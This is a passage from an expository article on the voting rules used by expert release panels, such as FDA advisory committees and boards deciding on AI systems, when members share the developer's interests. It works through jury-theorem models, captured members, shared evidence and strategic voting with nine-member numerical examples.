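# Voting rules for expert panels that decide whether to release a product or an AI system, when members share the developer's interests

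## What a release panel decides and why its members' interests matter

A release panel is a group of experts who vote on whether a product may go into use. The developer, the organisation that made the product, hopes for a yes. The best-documented such panels are the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and medical devices. The same kind of decision now arises for advanced AI systems. Regulators and company boards use panels because few other people can judge the evidence. For the same reason, members often have dealings with the developer. Someone who has spent twenty years working on heart drugs, for example, may well have taken money from a firm that makes them. The mathematical study of committee votes, which began with the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, offers a way to study how much those dealings matter and how far a well-chosen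 voting rule can make up for them.

Suppose a panel of nine experts is voting on whether to release a new painkiller. Two own shares in the developer, three have consulted for it, one runs a laboratory partly on its grants, and one hopes to work there when her university contract ends. The other two have no ties to it. All nine have read the same trial results, but each also has some private knowledge. For example, the cardiologist has seen how similar drugs affect frail patients, and the statistician distrusts the way the trial handled dropouts. Six vote for release and three against. What the regulator can learn from that count depends on why the six voted for release.

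In 2005, an FDA panel of 32 considered the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx. CBS News reported that ten members had done work for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, and that nine of those ten voted to keep Bextra on the market. Without those ten, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw it. This does not prove that money influenced anyone, since companies also like to hire experts who already think well of their products.

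### False release and false hold

A panel can err by releasing an unsafe product (a false release) or by holding back a safe one (a false hold). Doctors can often identify the victims of a false release afterwards, but people harmed by a false hold may never learn that a treatment existed.

Which error is worse depends on the case. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) tries to quantify this for drug trials, where the standard allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect passes by luck. The paper uses US data on the burden of disease to weigh both errors and find the allowance that minimises their combined expected loss. For pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness that the paper classes among those without existing therapies, the best allowance was 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter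 than the standard. The paper considers drugs that do not work rather than drugs that do harm, but the trade-off has the same structure.

Those who decide also do not always feel the consequences in proportion to their severity. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen studies of FDA approvals. In one of them, from 2002, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when media coverage of the disease was heavy and patient groups were wealthy. His explanation was that delay does the agency more political harm when a disease has public attention.

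Anyone who weighs the two errors ends up, knowingly or not, with a threshold of doubt: how strong the evidence of safety must be before she prefers release. Suppose a false release does harm $H$, a false hold forfeits a benefit $B$, and $p$ is the probability that the product is safe. Release is then the better choice when $pB > (1-p)H$, which in terms of odds means

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{H}{B}.$$

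*Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2024) defines the threshold of doubt as the ratio of how bad a false release is to how bad a false hold is. Someone who thinks a false release is nine times as bad wants odds of nine to one that release is correct, which is a probability of 90%. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad needs only a probability above 50%.

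### Rules and ballots

The decision maker is whoever sets the panel's rule or receives its advice, such as a regulator or a company's board. The simplest rule is a k-rule, under which the product or system is released if at least $k$ of the $n$ members vote for release. On a panel of nine, $k = 5$ is a simple majority and $k = 9$ is unanimity. A supermajority is a k-rule that requires clearly more than half of the votes, such as two thirds, or six of the nine. A member's vote is pivotal when it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. Under $k = 5$, a vote is pivotal only if exactly four of the other eight members voted for release.

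A binding vote settles the release, while an advisory vote informs a decision maker who may depart from it. The FDA's committees cast advisory votes. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the agency considers these votes but makes the final decision itself. Forrest and colleagues note that the FDA approved eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016 after a negative committee vote, and aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021 against its committee's recommendation.

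Binding and advisory votes also differ in how $k$ is set. In a binding vote, somebody has fixed $k$ in advance. Wong, Yang and Zhao (2022) point out in *Voting to Persuade* that in an advisory vote the decision maker picks the rule herself. She releases the product if the votes persuade her, so the working value of $k$ is the number of votes it takes to persuade her, and members know this when they vote. The distinction between binding and advisory votes is not always sharp. Wong and colleagues give the example of the US Congress, which passes bills by binding votes that the president can still veto.

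Both of these models give members two options. A panel can also use an ordinal ballot, whose options have a natural order, such as refusal, limited testing and full release. Limited testing is a monitored release, to few users or for a short time, before a further decision. A member who thinks the painkiller is probably safe but would like to see a thousand patients take it first can vote for limited testing.

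### Leaning, captured or merely mistaken

An interest in release can shift a member's vote slightly or replace her judgement altogether. For example, a decision maker who rates the harm of a false release at 4 and the benefit lost in a false hold at 1 prefers release once the probability $p$ that the product is safe exceeds 80%. A member who shares those values but also receives a private gain worth 1 on the same scale whenever the product is released prefers release once $p + 1 > 4(1-p)$, which lowers her threshold to 60%. She still wants to stop a product she believes is dangerous, and she reads the evidence as truthfully as anyone, but she needs less evidence of safety to favour release.

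A panel has a shared lean when every member's threshold of doubt is lower than the decision maker's. Kattwinkel and Winter assume a shared lean in their model, as do Wong and colleagues, and all members have the same threshold in both models. The painkiller panel is less uniform, since two members have no stake and the other seven have different stakes. The models still capture that members and the decision maker would agree completely if they knew the truth and disagree only when they are uncertain.

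If the private gain rises from 1 to 4, the member's threshold falls to zero. She is then captured, meaning she never votes against release, however bad the evidence. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models capture this way for courts: with some probability an outside power controls the bench, and a controlled bench returns the same verdict whether the accused is guilty or not. In that model the whole bench is captured at once, whereas a developer might capture only two of nine panel members. Either way, a captured member's vote carries no information about the product, unlike a leaning member's vote, which still carries some.

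Members can also all make the same error when none of them has an interest in the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces such errors to common causes, namely the evidence, methods and hypotheses that voters share. What misleads one voter is therefore likely to mislead the others. A secret ballot does not prevent this, because it can happen without members influencing one another. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who relied on the same theories and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. If the painkiller damages the heart in the second year but the trial ran for only six months, all nine panel members could miss the harm, even if none had any ties to the developer.

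In practice a lean is harder to separate from a mistake than these definitions suggest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half the auditors that the firm in question had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told they worked for the firm approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap is modest, but a line of text about an imaginary employer was enough to produce it. In a further experiment, paid volunteers acted as agents for a buyer or a seller, and Moore and colleagues also collected their private estimates and paid them for accuracy. The bias remained, and the researchers conclude that people believed their own slanted judgements. So an interest may change how a person interprets the evidence,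 as well as how much evidence they require.

### What members stand to gain

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, gives the standard definition in medicine. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or advancement, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as patients' welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects the judgement, so saying that a panel member has one does not accuse her of bias.

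Equity is the most obvious interest. Shares may rise on release, but they may also fall if the product later hurts people, so a shareholder who cannot sell quickly has some reason to fear a false release. Consulting fees give no such reason if they depend only on staying on good terms with the developer. Research grants and contracts can work like fees, though a whole laboratory may depend on them. According to GAO, the FDA asks members about all of these interests, and about the holdings of their spouses, dependent children and business partners. A stake in a competitor, if it affects a member's vote at all, would more likely favour a hold. In January 2025 the FDA let a member with stock in two competing firms, worth between 25,000 and 50,000 dollars, join a meeting on an injection for leg pain.

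That permission was a waiver, which lets a member take part despite a conflict. The alternative is recusal, which removes the member from the vote.

Career prospects put the most pressure on reviewers when the developer employs them. At the aircraft maker Boeing, some employees approve items on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A group of experts reviewed the company under a federal law and held more than 250 interviews there. According to The Air Current, they found that a reorganisation had made interference and retaliation harder but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Fear of retaliation could influence these employees' decisions even if they expected no reward for approving an item.

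A member may also be loyal to her field. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how one medical society wrote its treatment advice, quotes a Tufts University report on researchers who have staked their careers on a theory and "are likely to resist accepting" that their whole field has no substance. A member who believes in the technology may gain nothing for herself. But if she expects the product to do enormous good, her $B$ is larger than the decision maker's and her threshold of doubt is lower, just as if someone had paid her.

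Researchers disagree about whether these nonfinancial interests should be called conflicts of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that grouping them with financial interests confuses the question of how to manage conflicts, and they point to substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, reply that status, belief and ambition strongly influence behaviour and are often entangled with financial interests. The National Academies say that policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it necessarily corrupts more. For the design of a voting rule, the label matters less than the effect, because the rule has to cope with a low threshold of doubt whatever its source. Only some of those sources will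 appear on a disclosure form.

### The nine-member example

Voting rules can be compared exactly in a small numerical example adapted from Kattwinkel and Winter. A product is either safe or unsafe, and the two are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Each of nine members then privately sees a favourable or unfavourable sign. The sign is favourable with probability 2/3 if the product is safe and 1/3 if it is unsafe. Given the truth about the product, the signs are independent, so the example leaves out shared blind spots.

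A favourable sign is twice as likely from a safe product as from an unsafe one, so seeing one doubles the odds:

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{2/3}{1/3} = \frac{2}{1}.$$

A favourable sign raises the member's probability that the product is safe from 1/2 to 2/3. An unfavourable sign halves the odds, and one sign of each kind cancels out. This assumes that she reads her sign without bias. If she talked herself into seeing one unfavourable sign in four as favourable, she would report good news 75% of the time for a safe product and 50% of the time for an unsafe one. Her good news would then multiply the odds by only 1.5 for a listener who knew about her bias.

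Suppose somebody could collect all nine signs, correctly read, and $k$ of them were favourable. The odds of safety would be

$$L(k) = 2^{k} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{9-k} = 2^{2k-9}.$$

Five favourable signs give odds of two to one, six give eight to one (a probability of 89%), and seven give 32 to one (97%). A decision maker who insists on 90% would therefore want seven favourable signs, while members content with anything above 50% would want five. With five or six, they would disagree even if everyone could see every sign, and the decision maker sees only the votes.

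## How the number of votes required trades one error against the other

To work back from votes to evidence, the decision maker needs an assumption about how members vote. The simplest is that each member votes for release after a favourable sign and against it after an unfavourable one, without considering how the others will vote. In the nine-member example, any member with a threshold of doubt between 1/3 and 2/3 votes this way, because a favourable sign puts her probability of safety at 2/3 and an unfavourable one puts it at 1/3. A moderate lean is therefore harmless here and can even help. The member whose private gain lowers her threshold from 80% to 60% votes with her sign. Without the gain, she would vote against every product, because even a favourable sign would leave her below 80%. If her threshold falls below 1/3, she votes for every product, as a captured member does.

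### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each of $n$ voters is right with the same probability $q$, that $q$ is above 1/2, and that voters err independently. As $n$ increases through the odd numbers, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The share of correct tosses settles near $q$, which is above 1/2, so a long run of tosses almost always has a correct majority.

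Adding voters can quickly make a majority vote more accurate. If each voter is right two times in three, the majority is right 74.1% of the time with three voters, 85.5% with nine, and more than 99.9% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and its chance of error approaches 100%.

The theorem weights false releases and false holds equally. Under majority rule, a panel of nine releases 14.5% of unsafe products and holds back 14.5% of safe ones, but a regulator who worries more about false releases would accept more false holds in exchange for fewer false releases.

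### Where to set the bar

Let $p_0$ be the probability that the product is safe before anyone votes. A vote for release multiplies the odds of safety by $q/(1-q)$, and a vote against divides them by the same number. After $k$ votes for and $n-k$ against, the odds are

$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

As before, release is the better choice when the odds exceed $H/B$. Taking logarithms and solving for $k$ gives the best bar:

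$$k > \frac{n}{2}+\frac{\ln(H/B)-\ln\big(p_0/(1-p_0)\big)}{2\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

This rearranges a result from *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984). They proved that when members are equally skilled and err independently, no other way of turning votes into a decision has a higher expected payoff. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the approach to a more general setting.

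The first term is a simple majority and the second is a correction. In the nine-member example, the correction is 1.6 votes when $H/B = 9$, so the decision maker needs more than 6.1 votes, which means seven. When $H/B = 4$, she needs six. If nine in ten of the products that reach the panel are safe, the prior odds of nine cancel an $H/B$ of nine, and five votes are enough. Two regulators with the same $H/B$ can therefore be right to require different numbers of votes if one receives a larger share of safe products.

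The less accurate the members are, the more votes the decision maker should require. If each member is right only 60% of the time, the decision maker with $H/B = 9$ and even prior odds needs eight of the nine votes. At 55% the formula gives just under ten, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Nitzan and Paroush show in a corollary that when the prior odds and payoffs together outweigh all the members' votes, the decision maker should decide without consulting anyone.

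The correction does not depend on $n$, so a larger panel needs a smaller supermajority as a fraction of its votes. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives a version of the formula in which only the margin between the two sides matters. With independent evidence, a 52 to 47 vote is as strong as a 7 to 2 vote, since the margin is five in both. The decision maker who needs seven votes out of nine (78%) would need only 52 out of 99 (53%). If she required two thirds of the 99, she would hold back about 45% of safe products, because a safe product gets two thirds of the votes on average.

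Real panel members differ in skill. Nitzan and Paroush, and Shapley and Grofman, show that the best rule then gives each member a weight proportional to $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, where $q$ is the member's probability of being right. A member who is right 90% of the time gets 3.2 times the weight of one who is right two thirds of the time, so her vote should outweigh the votes of three such colleagues but not four.

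Weights like these are hard to use in practice because somebody has to grade the experts and a weighted vote cannot be fully confidential. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, calculate how much accuracy a panel loses by giving its members equal votes. In one of their examples, two members are right two thirds of the time and a third is always right. A weighted vote would never be wrong, but a simple majority would be wrong one time in nine if all three voted according to their own evidence. They also prove that the best k-rule is the same whether or not members vote strategically, if the members all want the same thing and each piece of evidence is simply favourable or unfavourable. When evidence comes in degrees, the best rule may depend on how members vote. The result also may not hold for a panel with a shared lean, because its members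 want something slightly different from what the decision maker wants.

### The error rates for nine members

The binomial distribution gives the error rates for the nine-member example at each required number of votes. The last column gives the odds of safety after exactly that number of favourable votes, assuming even odds before the vote.

| Votes required | Unsafe products released | Safe products held back | Odds of safety at exactly this count |
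|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 2 to 1 |
| 6 | 4.2% | 35.0% | 8 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 62.3% | 32 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 85.7% | 128 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.005% | 97.4% | 512 to 1 |

Raising the number of votes required from five to six changes the outcome only for products that get exactly five votes. Two thirds of those are safe, so the change holds back two safe products for every unsafe one it stops. That ratio is 8 to 1 for the step from six to seven, 32 to 1 for the step to eight, and 128 to 1 for the step to unanimity. A decision maker should keep raising the requirement as long as the ratio for the next step is below her own $H/B$. Unanimity makes sense in this example only if she thinks a false release is more than 128 times as bad as a false hold, and even then the panel will turn away 97 of every 100 safe products.

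Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, note that when the size of a committee is fixed, rules that differ by one required vote can rarely be ranked for all purposes. Which rule is better depends on how the decision maker weighs releasing something that should be held back against holding back something that should be released.

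### Captured members

If $m$ members are captured, a $k$-rule on $n$ members becomes a $(k-m)$-rule on the other $n-m$. With three captured members on the panel of nine, a six-vote rule requires only three favourable votes from the other six.

| Votes required, three captured | Votes needed from the other six | Unsafe products released | Safe products held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 64.9% | 1.8% |
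| 6 | 3 | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 5 | 1.8% | 64.9% |
| 9 | 6 | 0.1% | 91.2% |

With three of the nine members captured, a bar of six votes lets through 32% of unsafe products, up from 4.2%. Six was the best bar for a decision maker with $H = 4$ and $B = 1$, and her average loss was 0.26 per product. If she does not notice the capture and keeps the same bar, her average loss rises to 0.69. That is more than the 0.50 she would lose by dismissing the panel and refusing every product.

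If she does notice, she can raise the number of votes required to seven or eight, which are equally good for her, and her loss falls to 0.36. It cannot return to 0.26, because she in effect has a panel of six. The higher requirement offsets the three captured votes, but she still lacks the evidence those members would have contributed.

How far should she raise it? Each captured member adds one certain vote for release, which calls for one more vote. But each also leaves one honest voter fewer, and the number of favourable votes needed from the honest members falls by half a vote. On balance the best bar rises by half a vote per captured member:

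$$k > \frac{n+m}{2}+\frac{\ln(H/B)-\ln\big(p_0/(1-p_0)\big)}{2\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

The decision maker with $H/B = 9$ and even prior odds should require seven votes if no member or one member is captured, eight if two or three are, and nine if four or five are. If six are captured, even a unanimous vote does not justify release, because the three honest votes give odds of only eight to one.

This assumes that she knows how many members are captured, though she need not know which ones. Suppose she knows only that each member has a one in three chance of being captured, independently of the rest. A vote for release then multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 2. A vote against still halves them, because captured members never vote against release. An 8 to 1 vote would give her odds of 16 to 1 if she knew that exactly three members were captured, but only 7.4 to 1 if she knew just each member's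 chance of being captured, so she would need all nine votes.

A simple majority performs worst. If three of the nine members are captured, and safe and unsafe products are equally common, a majority vote is right two times in three, exactly as often as one honest member deciding alone. With a fourth captured member, the panel does worse than that one member. Laboratory experiments with biased voters had a similar result, according to a talk abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. Majority voting could lead groups to make worse choices than individuals make alone. The experimenters also told voters how well the available policies had worked elsewhere, which in theory should have removed the bias but did not.

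A bias milder than capture can do similar damage if every member has it. Suppose no member is captured, but all nine have the slant described earlier, so that a safe product gets each vote with probability 75% and an unsafe one with probability 50%. At a bar of seven, this panel releases 9.0% of unsafe products, compared with 0.8% for an unbiased panel. The best bar for the decision maker with $H/B = 9$ is now eight, where the panel releases 2.0% of unsafe products and holds back 70% of safe ones. Both figures are slightly worse than those for three captured members at the same bar. A disclosure form could in principle identify the three captured members, but it would be much harder to identify nine who are each slightly biased.

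### When every member reads the same file

The analysis so far assumes that each member has her own evidence. On a real release panel, most of the evidence is a single file that the developer put together and every member reads. Dietrich and List built their model for this situation. In it, the truth about the product affects the votes only through the file. Members still make independent errors in reading the file, but they share any error in the file itself.

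Suppose the file points the right way 80% of the time, whether the product is safe or unsafe, and each member reads it as an ideal expert would with probability 7/9. A single member is then right with probability

$$0.8\times\tfrac{7}{9}+0.2\times\tfrac{2}{9}=\tfrac{2}{3},$$

exactly as in the original example. Someone who examined the members one at a time could not tell the two panels apart. Their votes together, however, are worth very different amounts:

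| Vote for and against | Odds of safety, independent evidence | Odds of safety, one shared file |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 6 to 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 7 to 2 | 32 to 1 | just under 4 to 1 |
| 9 to 0 | 512 to 1 | just under 4 to 1 |

The odds cannot exceed four to one, because those are the odds that the file is right. Once seven of the nine have voted for release, the decision maker can be nearly certain that the file is favourable, and further votes add almost nothing to what she knows. Dietrich and List prove that, as the panel grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the file is not misleading, and the probability of safety after a unanimous vote approaches the probability of safety given a favourable file. If a decision maker's threshold is above that probability, no vote can meet it, and they remark that even a unanimous jury of ten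 million would not be enough.

With the shared file, requiring seven of nine votes releases 13.6% of unsafe products, compared with 0.8% when members have independent evidence. Requiring unanimity lowers this to 2.1%, which is still about 400 times the rate for independent evidence, and holds back 92% of safe products. Passing such a high bar depends mostly on luck, because all nine members must happen to read the file the same way, which is about as unlikely for a good file as for a misleading one.

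Adding members also doesn't help much. A simple majority of the nine errs 21.8% of the time, and no number of extra members could bring this below 20%. A second, equally reliable file based on a separate trial would help far more. If both files are favourable and their errors are independent, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right.

The developer's influence over the file also matters. Dietrich and List allow a file to be more reliable in one direction than in the other. Suppose that safe and unsafe products are equally likely, and that a developer chooses what to include so that the file looks favourable for 95% of safe products but also for 40% of unsafe ones. A unanimous vote for release can then raise the probability that the product is safe to at most 70% (odds of 95 to 40). A unanimous vote against release, in a large panel, gives odds of about 12 to 1 that the product is unsafe,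 because a safe product would seldom have such a bad file. The decision maker should therefore put much more weight on the panel's refusals than on its approvals, even if every member is honest.

Some work on correlated votes is less pessimistic. Dietrich and List cite Ladha (1992), who studied votes that depend on a few dominant schools of thought. In models of this kind, larger groups still approach certainty, as Condorcet concluded, if the correlation is not too strong, but they do so more slowly. The results differ because each vote in these models still has its own link to the truth. Kaniovski (2008) finds that positive correlation makes a jury of equally skilled members less accurate, and that adding members can reduce accuracy further until the jury reaches a certain size, after which accuracy improves.

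Real panels probably fall between these two cases. The cardiologist on the painkiller panel has experience with frail patients that is not in the developer's file, so her vote adds information that another reader of the file would not. But the independent columns above show the best case, and a panel whose members rely mainly on one file will be closer to the other column.

### What happens as panels grow

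If new members do bring new evidence, a larger panel can be much better than a small one, but only under a suitable rule. Suppose a tenth member joins the nine, with the same skill and an independent sign. If release still requires seven votes, false releases rise from 0.8% to 2.0% and false holds fall from 62% to 44%. If release requires eight votes, false releases fall to 0.3% and false holds rise to 70%. Adding or removing a seat therefore changes both error rates under a rule that requires a fixed number of votes.

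Di Tillio and colleagues study both ways of adding a member when evidence comes in degrees. Suppose each member's evidence is a score, and higher scores are more typical of a safe product. If every member votes for release when her score clears the same cutoff, the panel releases the product exactly when the $k$-th highest score clears it. On a panel of nine that requires seven votes, this is the third-lowest score, and under unanimity it is the lowest. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed, both ways of adding a member make the decision more accurate, meaning the panel could have fewer false holds for the same rate of false releases. This holds for members who adjust their cutoff to the rule, which the members in the nine-member example do not do.

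Under a proportional rule, such as 60% of the votes, the number of votes needed for release and the number needed to block it both grow with the panel. In a very large panel, the deciding score therefore has many scores above it and many below, and its chance variation averages out. As the panel grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty, as long as safe and unsafe products produce even slightly different distributions of scores.

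Under unanimity, or any rule where a fixed number of dissenters can block release however large the panel, the decision always depends on one of the few lowest scores, so averaging does not help. As the panel grows, it approaches certainty only if some scores are so bad that they almost rule out a safe product. Normally distributed noise meets this condition, but logistic noise, which has a similar shape with somewhat heavier tails, does not, because even the worst score leaves real doubt.

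Di Tillio and colleagues conclude that unanimity puts all the weight on the most worrying evidence, but is not inferior in general. It may be sensible when a single reviewer could find decisive evidence, such as a fatal reaction with a clear cause. It works poorly when a product's risks appear only as a slight excess of heart attacks, because no one member's evidence can settle the matter. Proportional rules work in both cases, so they are the safer choice for someone who does not know which kind of evidence to expect.

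Those results again assume that members adjust their votes to the rule. Di Tillio and colleagues add in a footnote that if members simply vote as their evidence points, the required share of votes must lie between the share that an unsafe product attracts and the share that a safe one attracts. In the running example, these shares are one third and two thirds, so a large panel with a 60% rule will almost always be right. A 70% rule is above both shares, and a panel that uses it becomes more certain to hold back every product, safe or not, as the panel grows.

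Captured members move this range upwards. If a third of a large panel is captured, an unsafe product gets 56% of the votes on average and a safe one 78%. A simple majority rule is then below the range, so the larger the panel, the closer it comes to releasing everything. A two-thirds rule, which is at the upper edge of the range for an honest panel, is now in the middle.

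## How members who want release respond to the rule

The error rates for nine members assume that each member follows her own sign, regardless of how many votes the rule requires. Members who know the rule have a reason to vote differently. A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, and a member who supposes that hers will do so can infer something about what her colleagues have seen.

### What a member can infer from being pivotal

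Take the panel of nine with a bar of seven, and suppose for now that every member thinks a false release and a false hold equally bad. The statistician has an unfavourable sign. On that evidence alone the odds of safety are 1 to 2, so she would vote against release. But her vote changes the outcome only if exactly six of the other eight vote for release. If they all vote by their signs, six favourable and two unfavourable signs lie behind their votes, and hers makes a third unfavourable one. The odds of safety are then

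$$2^{6}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3}=8.$$

A member who has no stake in the product and wants only the right outcome does better to vote for release even when her own evidence is against it. Her vote changes the outcome in only one case, and in that case the product is very probably safe.

Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that sincere voting is in general not a Nash equilibrium, even when all voters want the same thing. This means that a voter may do better by voting insincerely when everyone else votes sincerely.

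If her colleagues reason the same way, their votes for release carry less information, and her inference weakens. Suppose each member with an unfavourable sign votes for release with probability $x$. A vote for release then multiplies the odds of safety by $(2+x)/(1+2x)$ instead of 2, while a vote against still halves them. Under a bar of $k$, a pivotal member with an unfavourable sign faces odds of

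$$\left(\frac{2+x}{1+2x}\right)^{k-1}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10-k}.$$

The panel is in equilibrium when these odds equal the member's own $H/B$, here 1, because she is then content to vote either way. At a bar of seven this happens when $x$ is 0.32. (Panels can also settle into equilibria where everyone votes the same way regardless of the evidence. The theory mostly sets these aside, though they matter for collusion, below.)

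| Votes required | Members with an unfavourable sign who vote for release | Unsafe products released | Safe products held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 6 | 10% | 10.3% | 26.7% |
| 7 | 32% | 14.5% | 33.4% |
| 8 | 54% | 18.8% | 40.8% |
| 9 | 77% | 22.4% | 51.2% |

Raising the requirement from five votes to six still reduces false releases but increases false holds. Raising it beyond six increases both errors. Requiring unanimity produces more of both errors than a simple majority does, whereas if members voted sincerely, it would release only one unsafe product in about 20,000.

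Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) is known for this effect. In Kattwinkel and Winter's summary, a unanimity requirement can raise the probability of convicting an innocent defendant as the jury grows. Errors also persist as the release panel here grows under unanimity, with the share of unsafe products it releases approaching 25% and the share of safe ones it holds back approaching 50%.

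A moderate lean did no harm when members voted by their signs, but it raises the decision maker's average loss when they respond to the rule. If she thinks a false release is four times as bad as a false hold, six votes is still her best bar, but her average loss rises from 0.26 to 0.34. With $H/B=9$, requiring seven votes from sincere members would have given her an average loss of 0.35. When members respond to the rule, every bar gives her a larger average loss than the 0.50 she would get by refusing every product, so she should not hold the vote.

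Many people do vote this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six on a jury-like task. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual behaviour well, but the groups' decisions departed from it. This can happen because the group result depends heavily on how often members vote against their own information. If the nine members voted for release on half of their unfavourable signs, rather than 77%, unanimity would let through only 2.6% of unsafe products (and 19% of safe ones). The direction of the effect on individual votes therefore seems better established than the claim that unanimity produces more false releases.

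A simple majority avoids the problem in this example. With a bar of five, a pivotal member knows that the other eight signs split evenly, so her own sign breaks the tie and she votes by it. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, traces the general reason to simple properties of games with common interests. If sincere voting under a rule gives the members the best result they could get, no member can gain by voting differently.

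### What discussion before the vote changes

Now suppose that all nine members tell each other their signs before voting. Because they all weigh the errors equally, nobody has a reason to lie. If five signs are favourable, everyone knows that the odds are 2 to 1 and votes for release, whether the rule requires five votes or nine. If only four are favourable, everyone votes against. Both error rates are then 14.5%, however many votes the rule requires.

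Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) used this kind of argument against Feddersen and Pesendorfer. It added two features of real juries to their model, communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. The 1997 version gives general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium with these additions, and shows that unanimity produces fewer errors in such equilibria than any other rule.

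Gerardi and Yariv conclude in *Deliberative Voting* that a wide range of voting rules can produce the same outcomes once members can talk. Under any rule short of unanimity, members who have agreed on a decision can all vote for it, and no single member can change the result by voting differently. Under unanimity, one member can block release, so some agreements that would hold under other rules fail.

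When members discuss a case before voting, they pool what they know and apply their own threshold of doubt. If the case meets that threshold, they cast as many votes for release as the rule requires. Discussion therefore prevents the worst results of unanimity, but it also means that a decision maker can't prevent false releases by requiring more votes.

All this assumes that members want the same thing and know it. On the painkiller panel, seven members have stakes of different sizes and two have none. Suppose release needs all nine votes and the two independent members have high thresholds of doubt. A member who consults for the developer and has seen an unfavourable sign can work out that reporting it will matter only if those two are close to their thresholds. In that case she wants release, so she doesn't report it.

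Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show that unanimity can support full information sharing only if it is common knowledge that all members have identical preferences. They also argue that full sharing requires members to be somewhat uncertain about one another's preferences, so in their model panels do not deliberate better once everyone has declared her biases. The result depends on members being unable to prove what they say. When they can produce hard evidence, such as patient records, the ranking of voting rules reverses, and unanimity becomes the best rule for getting members to disclose it.

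Members also exaggerate when they cannot prove their evidence and know that their thresholds for acceptance differ. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, by Li, Rosen and Suen, studies two such members, each with a graded piece of evidence. If the committee combined their reports, the more favourable member would overstate her evidence and the other would understate hers. The paper proves that if better evidence never counts against acceptance, no fixed procedure can get both members to report their evidence exactly. At best, a procedure can sort each member's evidence into ordered categories, most simply through a yes-or-no vote. Each member still lowers her own bar when voting because she expects the other to raise hers. The paper nonetheless finds that with a suitable rule, both members do better by voting than by leaving the decision to one of them, however far apart their thresholds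 are.

### Binding votes when every member leans towards release

Kattwinkel and Winter prove that a decision maker who knows the whole panel leans the same way can do no better than a binding vote in which only the vote count matters. This holds even if she can commit to any procedure, including consulting members in sequence and deciding by lottery.

In their example, the members lean strongly towards release. The decision maker thinks the two errors are equally bad, so her $H/B$ is 1 and she wants release when at least five of the nine signs are favourable. The members' ratio is 1/16, so they prefer release whenever the probability of safety exceeds about 6%, which means at least three favourable signs. The decision maker's payoff is 1 for releasing a safe product, −1 for releasing an unsafe one and 0 for refusing. If she could see every sign, her average payoff would be 0.36.

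The decision maker cannot get honest votes by setting the bar at five. If a member has an unfavourable sign and her colleagues vote honestly, her vote decides the outcome only when four of the other eight signs are favourable. With four favourable signs out of nine, the odds of safety are 1 to 2. The decision maker would refuse release at those odds, but the member accepts odds as low as 1 to 16, so she votes for release. A bar of four fails for the same reason. Her vote then decides the outcome when three of the nine signs are favourable, and she still wants release at the resulting odds of 1 to 8.

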